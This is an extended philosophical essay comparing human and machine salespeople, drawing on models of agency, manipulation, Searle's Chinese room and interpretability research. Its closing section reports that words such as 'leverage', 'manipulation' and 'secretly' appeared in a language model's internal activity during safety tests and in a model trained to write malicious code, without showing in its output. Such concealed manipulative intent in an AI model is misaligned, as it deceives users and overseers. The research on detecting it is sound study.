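# Whether an autonomous, goal-driven machine differs in kind from a human agent in its dealings with people

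## What is being compared, and what a difference in kind would be

People influence one another by advising, bargaining, flattering, nagging, threatening and selling, and philosophers and lawyers have long tried to separate the acceptable forms of influence from the rest. Software that pursues goals now does some of the same things to people, sometimes with no human watching. Does such a machine deal with people as a human would, only faster and better informed, or do dealings with it lack something that matters in dealings between people?

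The degree view holds that human and machine influence differ only in amount, with the machine predicting better, trying more often and tiring less. The kind view holds that the machine lacks something, perhaps a mind, goals of its own, or the standing to answer for what it does, and that this changes the nature of its dealings with people. Rules about salesmanship and medical consent developed around human influencers. They still apply to machines if the difference is one of degree, though they may need tightening, but if it is one of kind, even words such as "manipulate" and "wrong" may not apply to machines in the same way.

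Suppose a shop sells washing machines through a chat window on its website. A woman asks for the cheapest model. She is the target, the person the seller is trying to influence. She mentions in passing that her old machine leaked and ruined the kitchen floor. The seller sympathises, asks what the repairs cost, brings up the floor twice more, and recommends a model with a leak sensor at nearly double the price. She buys it. Now suppose the same buyer has this conversation twice, word for word the same, once with a human typing and once with a machine. She does not ask whether the seller is a human or a machine, and nobody tells her. Each seller adapts its words to make the sale. If she had complained about her electricity bill, each would have talked about running costs.

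Since the two transcripts match, any difference in kind between the sales has to lie outside them, in what produced the words or in who can answer for them. But assuming identical words hides any advantage the machine might have in predicting this buyer, because a machine that predicted the buyer better than the human did would probably have chosen different words.

### Agents, and two meanings of "autonomous"

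Both sellers are agents. An agent here is anything that uses some model of its surroundings to choose among actions in pursuit of a goal. It is goal-driven in that it chooses actions by how well it predicts they will serve that goal.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites two other definitions. The first, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. The second, common among philosophers, is much narrower and defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The paper then loosens it by letting "intention" mean any impetus to act, so that it covers software too. Whether the machine seller has intentions is one of the points in dispute, and a definition that either required intentions or attributed them to anything with an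 impetus to act would settle that point in advance.

The word "autonomous" is more confusing because engineers and philosophers mean different things by it. In robotics, it refers to operational autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without a human operator. Formosa (2021) explains in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* that a machine has more operational autonomy when it can act in a wider range of conditions without real-time human input. Feng and colleagues treat it as a choice that developers make. Without changing a system's abilities or tools, developers can set it to consult its user before every step or to run while the user only observes. The machine seller is close to the second setting, since the shop's owner looks at the sales figures once a month.

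Personal autonomy is the ability to examine and revise one's own motives and goals. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) traces this sense to the Greek words for "self" and "law" and to Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law. Formosa sets out several modern versions, including Harry Frankfurt's, on which a person acts autonomously when she acts on desires she wants to have. The human seller might decide that she dislikes frightening people into buying sensors, and stop. The machine seller could run for years without an operator, but if its designers fixed sales as its goal, it would have no way to question that goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's argument, draws the contrast in terms of means and ends, since a system built to maximise a fixed goal can find ingenious ways to reach it but cannot choose the goal itself.

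"Fully autonomous machine" can therefore mean two things. An engineer may take it to mean a machine that needs no human in the loop. Totschnig uses "full autonomy" in the philosophers' sense, which includes the power to set one's own goals. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might come to change its final goal. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have held that no rational machine would do this, because giving up a goal is a poor way to achieve it. Totschnig claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone can build one now. But asking whether a fully autonomous machine *in his sense* differs in kind from a person already assumes that the machine can set its own goals, which is one of the properties in dispute. The machine seller in the example has only operational autonomy, and whether any machine could have personal autonomy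 remains open.

The human seller's independence is limited too, since her manager sets her targets. In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Thomas Christian Bächle argues that strictly speaking nothing is fully self-sufficient or self-directed, because people also depend on language, social rules and their bodies. He concludes that contrasting human and machine autonomy is unproductive. That seems hasty, since the human seller may be the only one who can ask whether her targets are worth meeting, even though both sellers depend on things outside themselves.

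### Manipulation and its neighbours

A physician wants a patient to take a drug that he needs. If she explains what it does and he comes to agree that he should take it, she has used rational persuasion. If she threatens to stop treating him unless he takes it, she has used coercion. He still chooses, but she has made the consequences of refusing too bad for a reasonable person to accept. If she holds him down and injects him, she has used force, and he makes no choice.

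Suppose instead that she lets him see how upset she will be if he refuses. He is not convinced that the drug is his best course, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he takes it. This version comes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 history of informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes among the early philosophical accounts of manipulation. The patient could refuse without great difficulty, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward, rather than because reasons have persuaded him.

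Manipulation, then, is influence that is neither force (counting coercion as a kind of force) nor rational persuasion, but meeting that description may not be enough to make influence manipulative. A man who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer hardly any reason to hire him and makes no threat, yet few people would call him a manipulator. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation also requires trickery, pressure, damage to the target's reasoning or a certain state of mind in the influencer.

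The washing-machine sale falls in the disputed part. A leak sensor is a sensible purchase for someone whose last machine leaked, and the first mention of it gives the buyer a reason. Returning to the ruined floor a third time gives her no new reason. If it leads her to buy, it does so by keeping her attention on something she fears, which is close to one of the encyclopedia's opening examples of manipulative tactics.

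The manipulation discussed so far is the ordinary kind that happens in daily life. In debates about free will, the word has a more drastic meaning. Philosophers imagine someone who reprograms all or most of a person's mental states at once, by engineering the brain directly or by supernatural means, and ask whether the victim still acts freely. Neither seller does this to the buyer, who buys a more expensive washing machine but keeps her character and nearly all her beliefs.

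### The test for a difference in kind

Mortimer Adler's *Intellect* (2020) restates a distinction between differences in degree and differences in kind from his 1967 book on humans and other animals. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as when one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. This meaning is stricter than the casual one, in which a "difference in kind" is often just a very big difference.

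A large difference is not necessarily a difference in kind. A four-kilometre runway at an international airport is more than thirteen times as long as a 300-metre airstrip, and the two hardly look like the same sort of place. Yet both have length, and a builder could extend the airstrip to four kilometres without passing any point at which length first appeared. Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper on Adler's book, describes how a difference of degree looks like one in kind when the gap is large and no intermediate example is at hand. A machine seller that conducts ten thousand chats at once looks like a different sort of thing from a human who conducts one, but there are intermediate cases, such as a human who handles three or four chats or a modest program that might manage forty.

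A difference in kind requires more than one party having a property that the other lacks. If any property counted, a man with two arms would differ in kind from a man with one, as Economos observes, and every physical object would differ in kind from every other because of its location. A human seller has a pulse and a machine seller does not, but this does not matter to a woman buying a washing machine. For a difference in kind, one party must have a relevant property that the other lacks altogether, and the lack must change how one should classify or judge the interaction.

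A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, slightly extended, shows what passing the test looks like. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that people cannot help bumping into one another. He uses the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. If the train had instead lurched and thrown Jones against the rival with the same force, the rival would be just as late, but the shove would be an accident rather than a wrong, because Jones would not have intended it. The kind view requires a property that makes the same sort of difference between the two sales as intention makes between the two shoves.

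Adler points out that two things differ in kind if one has even a single property that the other lacks. Finding more such properties makes us surer of the difference but does not make it greater. He adds that things which differ in kind can also differ in degree in any number of ways. Counting the similarities between human and machine sellers, or the tasks at which machines outperform people, therefore does not settle whether the two differ in kind.

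A difference of degree can also bring about a difference in kind. People can walk on ice but not on water, though both consist of the same molecules moving in different ways and at different speeds. Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" when an underlying difference of degree explains it, and "radical" when none does. The long runway also differs superficially in kind from a shorter one if only the long one can take an airliner. Adler believed that human conceptual thought differed radically from anything in other animals and was probably beyond physical explanation. By Economos's account, though, he accepted that a robot able to converse as plausibly as a person would prove him wrong.

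The kind view of influence can be more modest. Someone about to cross a lake on foot has good reason to care whether it has frozen, whatever the underlying physics. So a defender of the degree view must do more than point out that brains and computers are both physical machinery. A defender of the kind view who relies on the machine's greater powers must also name the new property that appears once those powers pass some threshold, and show why it matters to the buyer.

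### Three questions about the two sellers

With the terms fixed, the dispute over the two sellers comes apart into three questions:

- Does one description, that of an agent choosing words so as to reach a goal, fit both sellers?
- Do both sellers manipulate the buyer?
- Do both sellers wrong the buyer?

Suppose a human seller and a machine seller both predict how a buyer will respond to various sentences and pick the one most likely to end in a sale. Even so, only the human manipulates her if manipulation requires an intention to lead the target astray and the machine has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones raise purchases. The algorithm could easily settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a human had chosen them on purpose. Some philosophers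 deny that manipulation requires any state of mind, and others allow that software manipulates only in a looser sense.

Even if both sellers manipulate the buyer, they may not wrong her, because manipulation is not always wrong on balance. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. An honest way to help would have been better, but it is hard to say that he should have let her go back. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong simply as manipulation, and that a manipulator who does wrong does so by infringing some other right of the target's. On Gibert's account, to show that either seller wronged the buyer, one would have to identify which of her rights that seller infringed.

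Even if the machine did not manipulate the buyer, or could not wrong anyone, she might still have a complaint against the shop that set it to work on frightened customers without checking how it made its sales. So one person can consistently hold the degree view about how the two sellers choose their words and the kind view about whether each wrongs her.

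## The case for a difference of degree: one model of an agent fits both

The best argument for a difference of degree is that one account of how an agent chooses fits both the human seller and the machine seller. If it does, many of the differences between them are differences in the size of the same quantities. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) set out such an account in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They had in mind recommendation engines, video games and fitness trackers, whose reward depends on what a person does next, such as clicking, buying or going for a run.

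### A model that leaves out what an agent is made of

The model begins with an agent that must choose an action while the world around it is in a certain state. When the agent is trying to influence someone, that person is part of the world around it, and what she has said and done so far is part of the state. The agent rates each possible action by its expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, in which likelier outcomes count for more:

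EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

In the washing-machine chat, the symbols mean the following:

- *a* is one action out of *A*, the set of actions open to the seller. It might be a message that describes the leak sensor.
- *sᵢ* is the present state, out of *S*, the set of possible states. The woman has asked for the cheapest model and mentioned her kitchen floor.
- *sⱼ* is a state that might come next. She buys, asks another question or closes the window. The sign Σⱼ means that one adds up the results for all of these.
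- *P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ)* is the probability that *sⱼ* follows if the seller does *a* in the present state.
- *U(a, sⱼ)* is the utility of that outcome, a number for how well it serves the seller's goal. It depends on the action as well as the outcome, because a sale made with a discount brings in less than the same sale at full price.
- *EU(a, sᵢ)* is the total, the expected utility of doing *a* now.

Suppose the message about the sensor has a one-in-five chance of ending in a sale, a sale is worth 100 to the seller, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The message's expected utility is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. The seller calculates the expected utility of every other action in *A* the same way and takes the action with the highest total, a step written "argmax" in mathematics. Once the buyer answers, the seller uses her answer to adjust its estimates and chooses again.

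The model separates an agent's beliefs (*P*) from its wants (*U*). Two sellers may therefore frighten a customer for different reasons. One misjudges how she will take the message, while the other knows it will frighten her and sends it to get the sale.

No real seller completes this calculation. A chat seller could write more sentences than it could ever compare, and it does not know everything that might follow from any of them. Burr and colleagues therefore adopt the idea of bounded rationality from Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s. Real agents lack information, memory and time to compute, so they rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good enough answer. A human seller may have learned that customers who mention small children will pay for safety features. A program may have learned by trial and error which messages tend to work with which customers, without working through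 the outcomes one by one. Burr and colleagues grant that the heuristics of people and programs are "of very different kinds", but they make no further use of the difference in their model.

Burr and colleagues state that their description of an agent applies whether it is biological, social, software, hardware or a mixture. Their cases all put a program in the seller's position and a person in the buyer's, but they add that the analysis applies to other pairings, and the formula could also describe a human seller. When they wrote, people could hardly converse with such programs, which learned mostly from clicks and other traces of behaviour. The same formula describes the choice made by a seller that composes its own sentences, although the *A* it chooses from is vastly larger.

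### Influence sorted by what it changes

The buyer is also an agent, with her own options, beliefs about what will follow from them, goals and shortcuts. Burr and colleagues use this to sort the ways of influencing her by which part of her decision they affect. The machine examples below are theirs or close to theirs, and the human ones are easy to think of.

| Form | What it acts on | Human instance | Machine instance |
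|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the target | A timeshare agent holds back a promised gift until the visitors have sat through a sales talk | A website makes visitors watch a promotional video before they reach what they came for |
| Deception | The target's assessment of the outcomes | A car dealer winds back the mileage | A recommender displays a headline that misdescribes the article behind it |
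| Trading | The offer itself, so that both sides expect to gain | A bookseller sets aside a novel that a regular customer will enjoy | A news site picks the articles a reader is likely to value, because those earn clicks |
| Nudging | The target's biases and shortcuts | A waiter asks "still or sparkling?" and does not mention tap water | An online bookshop preselects the e-book instead of the paperback |

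Some of these words have a broader meaning here than in ordinary moral talk. In the model, even an unskippable video counts as coercion, as does a physician's threat to stop treating a patient, because both put a condition on something the target wants to do. Real cases can be hard to classify. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case against Facebook, in which regulators considered whether playing on people's fear of social isolation was a form of extortion or merely a set of terms that users were free to refuse.

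"Persuasion" is wider too. It covers both trading and nudging, so it includes many tactics that work without giving the target any reasons. Much of what philosophers discuss as manipulation falls under nudging, including the seller's return to the ruined kitchen floor. The seller says nothing false, removes no option and doesn't change the price. The paper describes a recommender that uses emotional associations to steer users towards an item that is worse for them. It says this is not deception, because the recommender does not misrepresent the options.

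A nudge can also serve the person it targets. One fitness tracker in the paper reminds its wearer to get ready for the 11:15 bedtime she chose herself, as a husband might. Trading need not involve any kindness. The trader works out what the customer wants but does not make her wants its own goal, and it benefits her only as a means to its own gain. This is true of the news site and may well be true of the bookseller.

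Repeated dealings can change the target herself as well as her next decision. A reader clicks on articles that suit her politics, the recommender offers more of them, her views shift, and she starts clicking on more extreme ones. Burr and colleagues call this a second-order effect and treat it as a possibility that needs study. They cite a finding that political polarisation had grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet, which is evidence against putting most of the blame on recommenders. A circle of like-minded friends could have a similar effect on the reader.

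We can classify an influence without knowing who is exerting it. To decide whether a message deceives, we compare what it leads the target to expect with what she will get, and the result is the same whether the message comes from a dealer or a program. A regulator could use the classification to extend the existing rules on sales talk to machines without first settling what machines are.

### The weight on the buyer's interest

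Someone who believes the difference is one of kind might object that classifying tactics leaves out what matters, because a human seller can care about the customer. The model can represent at least something like caring. Burr and colleagues give no figures for a seller, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose the seller can send one of two messages. The candid one explains what the leak sensor does and what it adds to the price, and leads to a sale with probability 0.2. The emotional one dwells on the ruined floor and leads to a sale with probability 0.3. Either sale is worth 100 to the seller. A buyer who responds to the candid message gains 40, because she buys only if the sensor is worth the money to her. A buyer who responds to the emotional message loses 20, because she has bought something she would not have chosen in a calmer mood. If there is no sale, nobody gains or loses.

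Let *w* be the weight that the seller gives to the buyer's interest. At *w* = 0 the seller ignores her, and at *w* = 1 it counts a gain of hers exactly as much as its own. The two messages then have these values:

- candid: 0.2 × (100 + 40w) = 20 + 8w
- emotional: 0.3 × (100 − 20w) = 30 − 6w

A seller that ignores the buyer sends the emotional message, which is worth 30 to it, against 20 for the candid one. A seller that gives her interests half the weight of its own (*w* = 0.5) still sends the emotional message, which is then worth 27 against 24. A seller sends the candid message only when 20 + 8*w* is greater than 30 − 6*w*, that is, when *w* exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71.

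The value of *w* therefore separates a decent seller from a manipulative one, whether the seller is a human or a program. A human on commission with a *w* of 0.5 frightens the buyer, while a program with a *w* of 0.8 does not.

The threshold depends on how well the emotional message works. If that message sold with a probability of only 0.25, any *w* above about 0.38 would keep the seller candid. If it sold with a probability of 0.4, the threshold would rise to 1.25, and even a seller that valued the buyer's interest as much as its own would frighten her. A more effective persuader needs more regard for its target to treat her equally well. Someone who holds the degree view can therefore find powerful machines alarming without claiming that they are a new kind of thing.

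Decent people may not make such calculations at all. A human seller might refuse to frighten customers whatever the commission, and it would be odd to describe her refusal as a high value of *w*. The model can instead represent her by removing the emotional message from *A*, so that she never considers it. But a designer can remove the same message from a machine's options. Decency may therefore be a limit on what an agent will consider rather than a weight, but it still does not distinguish humans from machines. The model cannot settle whether a weight or limit that someone else put in a program amounts to concern for anybody, which is a question about minds and goals.

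### Agents at a level of description

The two sellers match partly because the model leaves so much out. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend this way of proceeding. On their account, nothing simply is or is not an agent. It is an agent at a level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of observable features in terms of which one describes the system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

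- interactivity, in that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy, in that it can also change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, in that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

"Autonomy" has a weaker sense here than it does in engineering or philosophy. A program that sends a message unprompted is already autonomous in this sense.

The woman buying a washing machine can observe only the messages in the chat window, their timing and the offers they contain. Both sellers answer her, can write first when she goes quiet, and can switch approaches when one keeps failing. At her level of description, both are therefore agents by this test.

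Floridi and Sanders then define moral agents in the same way. One sets a threshold on the observable features, for instance that no message may misstate a price. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if even one violates it. The definition requires neither free will nor a mind, and they speak of "mind-less morality". They accept that software, animals and organisations can then count as moral agents. Burr and colleagues observe that the programs they study would qualify, but they do not commit themselves, partly because animals that nobody normally regards as moral agents would qualify too.

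Two sellers who are indistinguishable to a user in a chat window can be easy for an engineer to tell apart, because the engineer considers different features. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, compares the user's view of a program with that of the designer, who can see the table of rules that controls it. The paper argues that if the program cannot modify that table, the designer's view does distinguish it from a human, so the program is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

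*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), also by Floridi and Sanders, addresses the worry that this approach is relativist, which would make agency a matter of taste. It distinguishes levels of abstraction from levels of organisation. Cells and organs are levels of organisation because they are layers of the body itself. The buyer's view and the engineer's view are levels of abstraction because each selects different facts about the same seller. Once someone has chosen which features to consider, whether the seller has them, such as whether it sometimes writes first, is a matter of fact. But the choice of features has to serve some purpose, and the degree view still needs a reason for choosing the buyer's.

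### Predicting a seller by what it wants

Daniel Dennett gives a reason of sorts when he argues that describing something as an agent can reveal a pattern that no other description would. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics, which is how a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

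The shop's owner can predict what her sellers will do when the next customer mentions a flooded basement if she treats each as something that wants a sale and has noticed the customer's worry. She will expect both the human and the program to bring up the leak sensor, and she will usually be right. She could not work this out from the human's neurons or the program's parameters. She will not predict their exact words, but Dennett points out that nobody could do that for a politician's speech either, even when confident which side the politician will take.

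To show that such predictions describe something real, he imagines Martians with a perfect command of physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they have missed a fact about the world if they do not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. He compares this to an engine, where spark plugs of different makes fit the same socket. Society also has "sockets" that many different things fit, and the shop's chat window is one of them. Many different sentences would have sold the sensor, and it seems that either seller could have written them.

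Dennett draws a much stronger conclusion, that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, though he admits that his earlier arguments for it had persuaded few people. The degree view needs only the weaker claim that the same pattern is really present in both sellers, since each pursues a sale in light of what the buyer has revealed.

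### Sellers that are part human and part machine

Much selling is done by people and machines together, rather than by one or the other as in the examples so far. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo study what they call social machines, systems in which people carry out some of the steps and software organises the rest. In the ESP game, a website pairs strangers at random and shows them the same picture, and they score points when both type the same word for it. The players take part for fun and don't need to know that the system as a whole produces accurate labels for images. The game's makers estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

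Cristianini and colleagues count a system as goal-driven if it chooses its own actions and does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. They apply this definition to organisms, artefacts and organisations alike. An excavator alone does not qualify because it does nothing without a driver, but together they qualify. A system can also pursue a goal that none of its participants has. The bidders in an eBay auction each want to pay as little as possible and to conceal how high they would go, yet the auction as a whole finds the person willing to pay most.

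Suppose the shop hires a third seller, a man who types whatever sentence the software suggests. The software has learned which lines work from the replies of thousands of earlier customers. The buyer is dealing with a human who presses the keys, but the words come from a system made up of a program, its records of other people and perhaps a manager's targets. The more suggestions the man may reword, the closer he comes to the ordinary human seller. The degree view needs intermediate cases like these, and shops can create as many as they like. They show that control over the words can pass from person to program in small steps, though other things, such as who can be ashamed of the words, may not pass with it.

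### The thermostat objection

The model's breadth is also its main weakness. Cristianini and colleagues list a thermostat as a simple autonomous agent. It senses the room's temperature and takes whichever of its two actions brings the room closer to the target. An assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions is not autonomous by their definition, because someone else has chosen his actions. That may be useful to say about control, but if a description ranks a thermostat above a factory worker for autonomy, fitting it is hardly enough to put a machine on a par with a person. Firms fit the model as well. A supermarket chain sets its prices to make money, but few people think that dealing with one is just like dealing with a neighbour.

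The objection would defeat the argument if the model fitted everything equally well. Dennett notes that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everyone already knew it would. He excludes the lectern because describing it this way adds no power to predict.

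*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. The thermostat looks like a poor candidate by this standard, since one simple mechanism explains each time its switch closes. The machine seller does better. It expresses sympathy to one customer, quotes running costs to another and offers a third a discount, and a purely mechanical account of how it generates text would also cover many messages that have nothing to do with selling. The human seller passes for much the same reason.

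Defenders of the degree view can add that agency comes in grades. Dennett begins with a thermostat that has no concept of heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then gives it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins. He concludes that the thermostat and a human being differ in degree, though so greatly that understanding the thermostat tells one very little about how a human works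 inside.

Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, grade agency in a way that is easier to apply, by what an actor can do, how open or fixed its activities are, and how far it can interact with others. A temperature sensor scores low on all three. A moderator of an online forum has more agency than an ordinary member. A program that posts free text on a social network can do practically everything a person can do there. The machine seller would score close to the human seller and far above the thermostat.

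Yet the same paper holds that machines have no self-generated intentions or motives, and therefore lack what it calls direct personal agency. These positions are consistent, because Adler allowed that two things can differ both in degree and in kind, and that a difference in kind can grow out of a difference in degree. The absence of a magic moment therefore does not settle whether machines and people differ in kind.

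Burr and colleagues' model leaves out what an agent is made of, so its fit to both the human and the machine seller cannot show that the omissions are unimportant. Similarly, an engineer checking whether a bridge will hold can correctly treat a lorry full of sheep and a lorry full of gravel as the same load if they weigh the same, but her calculation is no evidence that sheep and gravel are alike in any other respect, because it includes only weight and its distribution. The model's fit does establish that the two sellers are the same at one level of description, as agents choosing words by their expected effect on the buyer. A consumer agency that wants to know how often customers regret a purchase can work entirely at that level and hold both sellers to one standard, but a buyer who wants to know whether the seller meant to frighten her needs a different level of description.

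## The objection that a machine has no mind and no goals of its own

Whether a seller meant to frighten a buyer is a question about the seller's mind, which the expected-utility model leaves out. Most arguments that machines differ in kind from people start from some omission of this sort. They pick a property and make three claims about it:

- People have it.
- Machines have none of it.
- Its absence changes how we should classify or judge a machine's dealings with people.

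A trait that makes a human salesperson different in kind from a machine must be relevant to the sale and missing from the machine. A pulse is irrelevant, and a machine can know plenty about washing machines. The usual candidates are understanding, feeling and having goals of one's own, and each is open to a different objection.

The claim that machines lack a property may be about existing machines or about any machine that could exist. A claim about existing machines is enough to distinguish the two sellers in the washing-machine shop. But someone who thinks that even a fully autonomous machine would differ in kind from a person has to show that no machine could ever acquire the property, which is much harder.

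### Understanding and the Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer does not understand what it writes is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who reads only English, alone in a locked room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. One sheet tells of a customer who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, and another asks whether the customer ate it. The man can't read either sheet, but he follows an English rulebook for choosing which symbols to send out in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, and sends out the Chinese for "no". The rules are so good that readers outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's.

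The argument has four steps:

1. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols by rules that mention only their shapes.
2. He understands none of the Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

In Searle's terms, the man's handling of the symbols lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. He does not know that the symbols are about a hamburger, as the people outside do. If the sheets had been about a flooded kitchen, he could have sold somebody a leak sensor without knowing he was selling anything.

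The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man is only one part of it. On this view, the man is like a single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which doesn't understand Chinese although the speaker does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

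Defenders of the systems reply can say that this leaves two understanders in one head. The man has no idea what is meant when he is asked in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he gives the right answer when asked in Chinese. On their view, some process in his head is keeping track of the hamburger, even if the English speaker has no access to it. Searle thinks that calling this process understanding assumes what the reply has to prove.

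It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about the man in Searle's Chinese room, because no person could do his job. If the program needed a billion multiplications to produce each word and he did one every second without sleeping, a single word would take him more than thirty years. What seems obvious about someone leafing through a rulebook may not hold for a process of that size, though this doesn't refute Searle.

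The argument is also narrower than people often suppose, because Searle does not deny that machines can think. He regards the brain as a machine, and his abstract says that "only a machine could think". He denies that running a program is enough by itself, and holds that an artificial thinker would need causal powers equal to the brain's. If his argument works, it applies to the machine seller as a piece of software, but it does not rule out a fully autonomous machine of some other design that understands.

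Even if Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, the claim that understanding matters to the buyer remains weak, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A seller without understanding would normally reveal this through its mistakes, but his assumption rules them out. A Chinese reader who asks the room how many pills to take gets the right dose. A message about a ruined floor frightens a buyer just as much if its author has no idea what a floor is. Understanding does matter if manipulation requires an intention, because it bears on whether the seller could have meant to frighten her.

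### Feeling and stakes

A human seller who loses a sale may lose her commission, and she may feel ashamed if a colleague catches her frightening customers. On the second version of the objection, nothing is at stake for a machine. A sale raises its score, but it doesn't enjoy making one or suffer from missing one. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off, but that is a loss to the machine only if something already mattered to it.

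People have stakes in their dealings with others, although a salaried sales assistant a week from retirement may have hardly any in a given sale. A customer could still hurt her feelings, and pity might still move her to recommend the cheaper product. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine can feel.

Several recent arguments that a machine cannot be conscious appeal to life. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, describes some of them. One view is that conscious states in animals play roles so finely detailed that current computer hardware cannot reproduce them. A stronger view, for which the paper cites Anil Seth (2025) and Ned Block (2026), is that consciousness needs living cells for some reason beyond the functions those cells carry out. Seth had earlier argued that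 consciousness rests on a feeling of selfhood, which depends on perceiving and predicting the condition of one's own body.

An animal has something at stake because it must keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits or die, and it senses how well it is doing through hunger and pain. A chat program has no such limits. If feeling grew out of the work of staying alive, a machine that does no such work might feel nothing, however well it wrote about feelings.

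Even if feeling began in living bodies, it might not require them. Hearts began as muscle, yet a mechanical pump can keep a patient's blood moving. A defender of the living-body view has to explain what living tissue contributes to feeling that nothing else could, and so far nobody has an explanation that most researchers accept.

### What researchers have found inside language models

People long argued about machine minds mostly from what machines did and how engineers had designed them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offer a different kind of evidence. They examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its activity passes through a series of layers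 before each token comes out.

They started from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously side by side, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can draw on. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in the model. For each token in its vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average over a thousand texts, made the model more likely to produce that token then or later. When one of these patterns is active, the model is ready to produce the token, even if it never does. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer.

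Besides preparing words for output, the J-space plays a part in reasoning. When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while writing an unrelated sentence, it wrote the sentence while "9" and then "7" appeared in the J-space. In a question that depended on how many legs an ant has, replacing the pattern for "ant" with the one for "spider" changed the answer from six to eight. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French but continued writing in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's multi-step reasoning but left its writing fluent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also contributed to the external commentary, replicated some of the findings on a different model.

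Some of the patterns look like intentions. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space even when the model's output gave no sign of them. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-space of a model trained to write malicious code.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, describe an experiment that comes closer to deliberate control in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country. The model seems to need the pattern to hold back the obvious word, as a seller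 might need to keep the price in mind to steer the conversation away from it.

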